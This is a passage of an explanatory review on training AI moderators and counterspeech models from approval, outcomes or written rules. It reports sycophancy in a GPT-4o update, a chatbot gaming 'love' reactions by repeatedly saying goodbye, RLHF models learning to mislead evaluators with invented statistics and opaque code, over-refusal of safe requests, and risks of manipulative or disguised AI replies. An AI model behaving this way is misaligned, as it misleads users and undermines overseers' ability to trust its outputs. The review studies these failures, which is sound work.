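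Supporters of the system can answer many of these worries by pointing out that AI writers can only propose notes and can't publish them to the general public by themselves. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes depends more on who evaluates a note than on who wrote it. The Community Writer has the same daily limits as other AI writers, and its notes go through the same scoring algorithm as everyone else's. Raters reject or ignore most of what it proposes. The public has far more control than it would if X simply attached Grok's verdict to posts, and outsiders can check the scores using the published data.

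The defence is a strong argument about who has authority over displayed notes, but a weaker guarantee of accuracy, because the raters' approval is both the training target and the final check. If raters have a consistent bias, such as trusting any note that links to a well-known newspaper, training can teach the model to exploit it, and the same raters will then approve the result. Over-optimisation could therefore occur even though people judge every displayed note. A bridging score helps with errors that one political side notices, but not with errors that both sides miss.

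Raters also have control over only the notes they are shown. Models decide which posts to consider, which drafts to discard and which notes to withdraw after a few ratings, and people never see most of these decisions. X has published the code for the Community Writer, which makes the process easier to inspect but doesn't give raters a vote on it.

Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can judge the dispute without doing all the research themselves. This might expose misreported sources, but it could also give raters two persuasive texts to assess instead of one. An accuracy audit would be a more independent check. Experts could examine a random sample of displayed notes without knowing who wrote them, and compare the error rates of notes by CN Grok, the standard Grok and people. X would have to keep the results out of the training data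 so that they don't become another training target.

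## Do preferred replies change behaviour? Counterspeech experiments

People who rate Community Notes are part of the notes' intended audience, so their approval is some evidence that a note works. Counterspeech is also supposed to change the later behaviour of the person who wrote the hateful post, but nobody asks that person to rate it.

A developer can steer a model towards counterspeech that judges prefer to read, that raters think would persuade the post's author, or that changes how the author behaves. A reply that meets one of these goals may not meet the others. In the cycle-lane thread, readers might like the friendly question best but guess that the reminder of Rule 2 would work better, and the angry resident might ignore both.

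### Preference pairs that nobody ranked

In *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 to write counterspeech using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they describe as aligning the model with human preferences. Their data came from a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same dataset. It had 396 training examples in each of four languages, each containing a hateful statement, five sentences of background knowledge and a reply. The team first fine-tuned the model to imitate the replies, then ran DPO on pairs of replies in which one was marked as preferred.

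The preferred text in each pair was the dataset's own reply. The team had GPT-4o write the rejected text, one or two sentences in support of the hate speech. Nobody compared two replies, so the "preference" in every pair is for opposing hatred over endorsing it.

A model that has already learned to imitate counterspeech hardly needs to be taught to prefer it to hateful sentences. Training can lower the DPO loss just by making hateful sentences that the model almost never wrote even rarer. The pairs don't show whether a question is better than a correction. They also have the same flaw as the hotel-review pairs, since all the preferred texts came from one source and all the rejected ones from another.

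The team measured how similar the generated replies were to the dataset's replies and also assessed them with JudgeLM, a language model used to evaluate text. The fairest comparison is between the same model before and after DPO.

| Language | Judge's score before DPO | Judge's score after DPO | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 1,191 | 30.4 | 43.0 |
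| Italian | 830 | 1,004 | 32.0 | 40.7 |
| Basque | 1,107.5 | 1,145 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 873 | 35.1 | 43.8 |

Wadhwa and colleagues write that the DPO model did best on every metric, but its score fell in Spanish, and a different version of Llama 3 without DPO scored higher in Basque. Replies became longer in all four languages, which may explain some of the gains, since judges often favour longer replies.

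One of the paper's examples shows the risk of relying on such scores. The model without DPO replied that a violent minority does not make all Muslims guilty. The DPO model replied that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims", which the paper presents as an improvement because it is more direct and closer to the background text. That text quoted Muslims who said the terrorists were not true Muslims, and the model turned this moral disavowal into a false factual claim that a hateful commenter could easily rebut.

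### Rewarding a predicted outcome

Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, based their reward on what happens after a reply. They used two outcomes. The first is the incivility of the conversation below the reply,

$$S = \alpha\sum_i \sqrt{u_i} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_i \sqrt{c_i},$$

where $u_i$ and $c_i$ are the numbers of uncivil and civil comments by user $i$, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The square roots make a pile-on worse than one persistent troll. Nine insults from one person add 2.4 to the score, and nine insults from nine people add 7.2. The choice of $\alpha$ means that one insult cancels out four civil commenters. A reply that ends the conversation scores 0, the same as a reply that draws one insult and four civil answers.

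The second outcome is whether the hateful user comes back and, if so, whether their new comment is hateful. The best result is that they come back with a civil comment, because this suggests that their behaviour has changed.

Hong and colleagues considered it difficult and arguably unethical to test generated replies in real threads, so they trained two classifiers on old Reddit conversations. Given a hateful comment and a reply, one classifier predicted how uncivil the conversation would become, and the other predicted whether the hateful commenter would return and, if so, whether they would be civil. These predictions, rather than raters' approval, determined the rewards in reinforcement learning. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received 2 points for a reply with predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high, minus the usual penalty for diverging from the original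 model. In a separate run, it received 2 points for a predicted civil return, 1 for no return and 0 for a hateful return.

Training raised the share of replies with predicted low incivility from 23% to 77%. Picking the best of ten drafts from a model instructed to keep the conversation civil reached 86%. But the classifier used to score these replies was also used to compute the training reward and to pick the best draft. When two graduate assistants judged 50 replies from each of three methods, their judgments put the methods in the reverse of the classifier's order.

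| Method | Predicted low incivility | Judged likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten drafts | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
| Imitating an existing counterspeech collection | 23% | 80% |

Many of the drafts the classifier picked were essays, letters or scripts for several speakers, which would look absurd in a comment thread. The assistants' ranking isn't the true one either, because they were guessing at effects and initially agreed on effectiveness only 64% of the time.

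The classifier was weak even on real conversations, where its predictions of low incivility were right 32% of the time. Medium threads made up 49% of the test data. If the rest were split evenly between high and low, random guesses of "low" would be right about 26% of the time, and about 24% of the threads that the classifier did not label "low" would in fact be low. Moving 54% of replies into the "low" category would then raise the true share of calm conversations by only about 4 percentage points (54% of the 8-point gap between 32% and 24%). This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the classifier is as accurate on replies trained to score well as on ordinary ones.

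Hong and colleagues defend the classifier by citing earlier work in which similar models predicted which of two replies to hate speech would lead to the more civil conversation, with F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75. This test is more relevant than sorting threads into three classes, because both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning depend on comparing replies.

A deeper problem is that a reply that preceded calm in an old conversation may not have caused it. People may answer more politely when the insult is milder or the forum friendlier. One of the team's results suggests this. After they fine-tuned a model on real replies that had preceded low incivility, the classifier predicted low incivility for only 18% of the model's own replies, fewer than before training. If the real replies had caused the calm, and the classifier had learned what they had in common, imitating them should have raised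 that share.

Outcome training also left the replies easy to recognise as machine-written. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that distinguished them from human replies almost perfectly, with a rounded F1 score of 1.00. The score was 0.86 for a model that only imitated counterspeech. The AI replies were generally more polite than human replies and less specific to the post.

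### What raters think would persuade

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replies improve when the model has more information about the situation. The study compared 36 configurations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Some received the preceding messages in the thread, the toxic user's earlier comments or a summary of that user's style and interests. Others had further training on counterspeech or on ordinary replies from political forums, and many combined several of these. Each configuration answered 128 toxic comments from five political communities on Reddit.

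For a preregistered study, the researchers chose seven configurations and 20 typical replies from each. They had 2,444 crowd workers judge the replies without context and another 2,353 judge them with context. The workers rated how likely each reply was to bring the toxic user back in a civil manner and to return the conversation to civil discourse.

Light personalisation helped a little. A model with no extra training that received the preceding messages and ten of the user's comments beat the baseline on adequacy and on persuading the toxic user, but only among raters who saw no context. Among raters who saw the context, the version that clearly beat the baseline on persuading the user had received only the preceding messages. Four versions with further training did worse than the baseline on nearly everything, although raters generally found them more human.

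The researchers traced much of this failure to the moderator's strategy. They compared a version with further training to one without, giving both the same messages and user history. The version without further training always included some sign of moderation, such as an instruction to the user or an appeal to a norm. The trained version had learned to argue like another commenter. It showed no sign of moderation in 90.6% of its replies, and 8.6% of its replies were toxic. Training also made replies much shorter (17 tokens on average across the trained configurations, against 73 without it), which could partly explain why raters disliked them.

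A developer relying on automatic measures would have chosen the wrong configuration. These measures ranked the configuration that seldom moderated among the best, and their ranking of all seven correlated at -0.43 with the ranking by raters who saw context. But the raters agreed very little with one another, so they were not a precise standard either.

*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, called the best configuration the first success at generating effective contextualised counterspeech. The 2026 paper is more careful, explaining that raters' judgements of how a reply might affect somebody else are not evidence that anyone's behaviour would change.

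### Asking the person being moderated

Researchers can get closer to measuring behaviour by asking the person who receives the reply. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers take the role of a user in one of 20 heated Reddit threads. Each worker exchanged three turns with an automated moderator, then rated whether its feedback was specific and fair and whether it had made them more cooperative and respectful.

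GPT-4 moderators with suitable prompts gave feedback that participants found specific and fair, but they struggled to make participants more respectful or cooperative. The best moderator was prompted to use Socratic questioning, which invites people to examine their own beliefs. It scored significantly higher than every other moderator on specificity and fairness, but not on the two questions about behaviour.

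Other workers who read the conversations gave the GPT-4 moderators scores similar to the participants' for specificity and fairness, but significantly lower ones for making the user cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues infer that observers miss some of the influence that the user feels. Participants may also have exaggerated how much they changed, since they were paid volunteers playing someone else and had just had a reasonable conversation. The observers' view arguably matters more for the rest of a forum, because other members see only what the user writes.

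### What hateful users did next

The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, replied to people who had posted hateful content on X and followed them for two weeks. They analysed 2,664 users, each randomly assigned to one of five groups. One group got no reply. The other four got either an appeal to empathy or a warning about consequences, in a generic or tailored version. Generic messages came from a small set of prewritten texts, while Llama 3 70B wrote each tailored message in response to the user's post. The replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

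The researchers counted each user's later hateful posts among up to 100 recent posts, checked whether the user had deleted the original post, and measured how the toxicity of the user's posts had changed.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
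| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The generic warning reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 per user, or about 11% (p = 0.022). Users who got the tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic one (p = 0.032). After adjustment for differences between users, tailored empathy led to toxicity 2.8 percentage points higher than generic empathy did (p = 0.048). Users who received tailored empathy were also less likely to delete their post than users who received no reply (p = 0.035).

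The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main analysis made 18 comparisons, so about one should be significant by chance. Four were significant, but none would remain so after a Bonferroni correction. The difference between the two warnings was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) in an analysis that let the effect differ for paying subscribers. A safer conclusion is that the tailored replies showed no clear benefit and may have done harm.

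We also can't tell whether the tailoring or the AI authorship was responsible, because every tailored reply came from a model and every generic one from a person. Bär and colleagues suggest that people recognised the tailored texts as AI-written and resented them, but did not ask the users. In a separate survey, 500 people recognised AI-written and human-written warnings as warnings equally well. Llama 3 therefore seems to have carried out the intended strategy, even though its warnings did not have the same effect as the human-written ones.

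This experiment tested contextualised generation. The team prompted Llama 3 and did not train it on any ratings or rankings of counterspeech, so the results can't show that training on approval makes counterspeech backfire.

Bär and colleagues' results do not directly contradict Cima and colleagues' findings. Cima and colleagues' baseline replies were already based on the toxic comment, as were Bär and colleagues' tailored replies. Cima and colleagues tested whether adding the thread and the user's history helped further, and they never tested a fixed message. Still, the two studies suggest that raters and recipients may react differently to machine-like writing. The replies that crowd workers rated most persuasive were also among those they found most artificial, and the person being corrected might not listen to a reply that sounds artificial.

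Results elsewhere are mixed too. Several earlier field experiments found that generic counterspeech, including appeals to empathy, reduced hate. Such appeals did not clearly help here, and Bär and colleagues suspect that X has become more hostile since those experiments. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a research review, concludes that results depend heavily on the speaker, the target of the hate, the strategy and the outcome measured.

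### Are outcomes a safer target than approval?

Unlike comparisons between replies, measured outcomes can show the value of not replying. In Bär and colleagues' experiment, users who got no reply deleted their posts more often than users in three of the four groups that got one. A reward model trained on such data could score not replying on the same scale as the replies and learn when it is the better choice.

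However, what a model learns would depend on which outcome it is trained on. Tailored empathy ranked second of the five options on later hateful posts but last on both deletion and toxicity. A model trained to reduce later hateful posts would therefore learn to use it, while one trained on deletion or toxicity would learn to avoid it. All three measures also leave out the people targeted by the hate. The 2023 review found some evidence that counterspeech makes targets and bystanders feel more empowered, so a reply could be worth posting even if its recipient never changes.

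Outcomes are also very noisy. With about 533 users per group, the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.45 posts for the effect of the generic warning. If the true effect is 1.03 posts, an experiment of the same size would find a significant result only about 63% of the time, and raising this to 80% would take about 800 users per group. This calculation suggests that the experiment could easily have missed small effects, although Bär and colleagues doubt that it did because their sample was larger than those of earlier studies.

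The problem is worse for training. Assuming the variation between users is roughly normal, a user who received the generic warning would post less hate than one who received no reply only about 54% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.16 in the Bradley-Terry model. A rater can supply a comparison in a few minutes, but each comparison of users' behaviour takes two weeks, and everything else that happens to the users in that time adds noise.

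Testing replies on simulated users would be faster and cheaper than running field experiments. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) ran each conversation between AI agents twice, with and without moderation, while keeping everything else the same, which no field experiment can do. Personalised messages worked best in the simulation, whereas tailored replies had no clear benefit on X, possibly because a simulated user receives the moderator's message as part of its prompt and language models are trained to follow prompts. A moderator trained on such users might learn to persuade language models but have little effect on people.

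Even a perfect measure of behaviour could reward manipulation. Suppose a moderator tells the angry resident, "Your employer reads this forum." If the resident believes it and never posts again, the count of hateful posts falls to zero, whether or not the statement is true. Hong and colleagues' second reward partly guards against this by scoring a civil return higher than no return. But if a friendly question brings half of hateful users back civilly and the other half back with more abuse, its average reward is 1, the same as for frightening everyone away.

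Personalisation increases the danger, because a model given a user's history could learn which kind of pressure works on them. Cima and colleagues warn that their techniques could be used for manipulation. They recommend disclosing the use of AI, limiting the profiling of users, having people review replies and letting users opt out. But disclosure might weaken the effect of the replies, if Bär and colleagues are right that people resist those they recognise as AI-written. Training a model only on outcomes would then teach it to disguise its replies as human-written.

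A platform could combine human judgement with measured outcomes when choosing replies. Moderators and members would first approve a short list of honest options, including not replying, and could reject a false threat even if it works. The platform would then assign the options at random and observe what users do, which could show that a popular reply doesn't work. At around 800 users per option, a large platform could run this test within weeks. A neighbourhood forum would have too few users, so it would have to rely on results from elsewhere or on its members' judgement.

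## When approval is over-optimised, and written rules as an alternative

A forum that cannot measure what its users do next has to train its moderator on what people approve of, and it can over-optimise for that approval. The clearest evidence of the effects comes from general-purpose chatbots, whose developers can collect far more feedback than most forums can. This evidence applies only partly to moderation, because a moderator's reply also affects everyone else in the thread, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person in private.

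### How quality can fall while the score rises

Training on approval can fail because the reward model mispredicts what raters would say, or because the raters approve of the wrong things. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of misprediction. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on comparisons that the stand-in had labelled, optimised a language model against them, and checked how the stand-in scored the results. For best-of-$n$ selection, true quality followed the formula

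$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

$R$ is the gain in true quality over the original model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that model, which grows with the number of drafts. $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in preference-based fine-tuning.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks at $d = 2.5$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 5$. The table converts this into numbers of drafts, using the usual estimate that KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

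| Drafts $n$ | Distance $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 196 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, 16 drafts (the number used in the Habermas Machine) achieve 79% of the best possible gain, and no developer would write enough drafts to lose it all. With a worse reward model, for which $\beta$ was 0.5, quality would peak at about six drafts and be back at its starting level by 147. In both cases the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice when quality falls.

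Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, and moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement. A penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve true quality at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Direct preference optimisation dispenses with a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes over-optimisation in such methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

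Random errors in the reward model would make optimisation improve quality less than the model predicts, but under simple assumptions they could not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose raters compared ordinary replies to the resident who insulted cyclists and always preferred the politer one. The reward model could learn that more politeness is always better, and the optimised moderator might then thank the resident for the insult.

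### How much more data helps

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling on the improvement that any method can get from a set of comparisons. Roughly,

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in average true quality, $\sigma$ is how much quality varies between replies, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that the replies' qualities are independent and follow a bell curve. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, letting the model drift further cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

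If $p$ is 0.1, the 252 decisive votes in Jundi and colleagues' comparison of professional and generated replies give a $\log(pM)$ of about 3.2. The 5,250 comparisons implied by the choices of Lee and colleagues' annotators give about 6.3. Twenty-one times as much data would therefore raise the ceiling by only 39%.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best quality that Aouad and colleagues could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth with $\log M$, which is also slow, and 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

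A small forum loses little by stopping at a few thousand comparisons if it also limits how far the model drifts. It may still need that many, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Newer language models may need fewer.

Both teams used a reward model in place of human raters, so their results don't account for the mistakes people make when rating. Collecting more ratings of the same kind will not correct those mistakes.

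### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

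The checks before release did not prevent this. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

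The case is a warning, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The company had also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

The danger for a moderator depends on who rates its replies. The angry resident would presumably give a thumbs-down to a warning and a thumbs-up to "You're right to be furious." Training on recipients' ratings could teach a moderator to stop warning them and to endorse their anger in front of the people they are angry at. Using other members' ratings would avoid this incentive but could create another, since those members may enjoy seeing an opponent rebuked. A bridging score would help if the members who enjoy the rebuke are all on one side.

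### What "love" reactions rewarded

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested a similar signal, the heart that users can attach to a chatbot's reply. About one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these "love" reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Their experiment was cleaner because the three versions of the chatbot differed only in how much weight the predicted reactions had in training. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

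| Version | Weight on predicted reactions | Change in "love" reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 100 reactions per 100,000 replies to 128. The 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little, because the score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons and has no fixed zero. Differences in score are more informative. If the scores are well calibrated, a gap of 0.25 means, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Safety violations also increased, from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both trained versions.

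The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the measured changes in reactions. The trouble was that people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

Training on approval changed the model's strategy as well as its tone, and the change in strategy, though less conspicuous, matters more for moderation. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, while the length of replies hardly changed. The drop occurred even in the moderate version, where Han and colleagues saw no obvious exploitation of the reward.

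The lost questions were ones like "How can I help you further?", which a forum may not need. A facilitator's questions are meant to draw out reasons, so users might react to them differently. But training a moderator on thanks or hearts could similarly reward it for wishing the resident a lovely day instead of asking what the cycle lane would change. Measuring approval would not reveal this shift, but a team could detect it by counting how often the model uses each strategy before and after training.

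### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Raters can also approve a reply because it has misled them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had 3 minutes per answer and the students had 10 minutes per program, and both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

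| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a different set of errors. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model's wrong answers contained invented statistics or selective quotations and had more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the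 students wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. This suggests the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself. However, only the question-answering experiments used rewards learned from people's judgements, while the programming experiments used two simple tests to imitate how evaluators check code.

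These results apply most directly to moderators that correct claims or add context, because raters of a Community Note may also be short of time and reward a note that is persuasive but inaccurate. They are less relevant to questions and calls for civility, which are usually neither true nor false. A warning could cite a nonexistent rule, but a rater with the forum's rules at hand can check that in seconds.

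Giving the raters who supply the training data more time may not be enough. The judgements behind the first row were made without a time limit, yet approval of wrong answers rose by about as much as it did with general preferences. Rewarding a verified fact, such as whether a source contains the quoted figure, would be closer to what worked in the experiment.

### Reward models that mark down frank explanations

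A moderator may have to explain why a comment is hateful, which can mean spelling out the stereotype behind it. Developers often use a ready-made reward model instead of collecting their own ratings, and such models seem to score such frank explanations lower. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had four language models explain 30,899 posts. Each model wrote three explanations per post, one based on the post alone, one with information about how offensive people had found it, and one with the targeted group and the stereotype as well.

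Two general reward models scored the fullest explanation above the middle one in only 28% and 23% of cases. They tended to score inoffensive language higher and negative language lower. The explanations also differed in content and complexity, so sensitive words may not fully explain these results.

Crowd workers leaned mildly the other way. On offensive posts, they judged the fullest explanation more faithful to the post than the middle one 59% of the time. They put all three explanations in the expected order only 21% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues also built their own reward model, which preferred the fullest explanation to the middle one 79% of the time. Because they trained it on the expected order, it favours frankness more strongly than the crowd workers did.

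If a forum used one of the general models to choose among drafts, it would tend to post "This comment may offend some readers" instead of a sentence that names the stereotype. With best-of-$n$ selection, this bias would get worse as the number of drafts grew. Unlike in the case of the "love" reactions, the reward model here mispredicts what people prefer, so the forum's own comparisons could help. Nobody in the study posted the explanations, so it is unknown whether the frank ones would have a better effect on a discussion.

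### Repairing a written policy

A developer can ask experts to write down what people want instead of inferring it from people's reactions. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to find gaps in these written rules. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples according to it. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguous wording and clarify the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied.

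Suppose the experts label "Go back to the city" as a personal attack, but the model does not, because the comment names nobody. The experts can see from this disagreement that Rule 2 is unclear about whether insulting a group counts. They can add a sentence to clarify it, which other moderators and users can then read. A thumbs-down on a reply would not have shown them what to change.

OpenAI says this process cuts the time needed for policy changes from months to hours and makes labels more consistent. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that well-trained moderators beat GPT-4 in every area tested, often narrowly, while lightly trained moderators performed about as well as GPT-4. Newer models may do better.

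The method still depends on experts, who may disagree as much as those in *PerspectiveMod*. Arguing over a sentence in the policy may, however, resolve more of their disagreements than averaging votes does. Repeated revisions can also overfit the policy to a small set of examples, so experts should set aside some labelled comments for a final check.

### Turning rules into a reward

The 2023 method labels users' comments, but a moderator also has to write replies. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used rules to train a model's replies. They were responding to a weakness in human feedback at OpenAI, where some annotators ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm had favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

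The researchers broke the desired behaviour into simple statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank the combinations. If a request deserves a refusal, a brief refusal without judgmental language is best, a judgmental one is worse, and complying is unacceptable. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and the total reward is

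$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{model}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

$R_{\text{model}}$ is an ordinary reward model, trained here on people's judgements of helpfulness. A fitting program chooses the weights $w_i$ so that, as far as possible, the total for a better reply is at least 1 higher than that of a worse one. Fitting takes minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response.

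In the cycle-lane thread, suppose the forum wants warnings to name the rule, but the ordinary reward model gives 1.2 to "Let's all be kind!" and only 0.4 to a warning that cites Rule 2. If the grader gives the statement "names the rule" a probability of 1 for the warning and 0 for the other reply, the statement needs a weight of at least 1.8 for the warning to score 1 point higher, since $0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2$. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weight must be at least 2.25.

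A written rule can also rank staying silent against replying, which comparisons between written replies cannot do. For example, a forum could specify that an empty reply is ideal when a comment breaks no forum rule and nobody has asked for help. Mu and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the grader could recognise such comments.

They compared rules with human feedback by training models of about GPT-4's size. The table shows how team members, who did not know which model had written each reply, judged the results.

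| Safety training | Replies free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score combining the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on rules had the higher combined score, which weights both columns equally. A developer who cared only about avoiding disallowed content would choose human feedback. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, automatic checks cleared 99.8% of replies from the model trained on human feedback and 96.0% from the model trained on rules.

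The comparison also depends on how well the team collected the human ratings. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few low-rated refusals of safe requests. Mu and colleagues corrected the data, but some of the remaining gap may have the same cause. They also tried human feedback on only 518 replies, the number they had labelled by hand to tune the grader's prompts, and this did slightly worse than the rules on both measures.

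A moderator that habitually steps into calm conversations is like a model that refuses safe requests. Too few low-rated interventions in the data could likewise encourage this habit. A written rule can state directly when the moderator should step in, but the forum still has to decide where to set that limit.

A model can also over-optimise against written rules by exploiting the grader's mistakes. For example, "Do you think that's acceptable?" satisfies a rule that requires a question, but it works as a reprimand. Grader quality matters a great deal. On the hand-labelled replies, the largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

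### Models that read the policy each time

Changing a rule-based reward takes one edit, but the developer then has to retrain the language model. Policy-following classifiers avoid retraining by reading the current rules whenever they label something. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download and run. A forum supplies its own policy, and the model gives a label along with its reasoning. The model could decide whether a comment breaks Rule 2, or check a moderator's draft before it is posted.

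OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that both gpt-oss-safeguard models reach an F1 score of 82.9% on an older moderation test, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5, a larger general model from the same company. On a test of toxic conversations, GPT-5 scores slightly higher, with 81.0% against 79.3% and 79.9% for the two safeguard models. Applying several policies is much harder. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that, on an internal test of this, the larger safeguard model was 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate.

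Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the new models, which can be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models where developers have few labelled examples and can wait for a well-explained answer. A neighbourhood forum fits that description, but it may not be able to afford the computing. Moderators can check the model's reasoning for a misread rule, though a plausible explanation doesn't prove the label is right.

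### Tact and cases nobody foresaw

Rules work best for qualities that a grader can check, and tact is harder to check than the presence of an apology. With their default settings, Mu and colleagues got poor results on the style of replies to people who mentioned self-harm, where the model was supposed to decline with empathy. Including about four times as many such prompts in training improved the style, so rules can teach some tact. But two warnings can both name the rule, avoid judgmental language and stay brief, while only one of them would calm the resident. Both would score the same under the grading rules, so only people's preferences can distinguish them.

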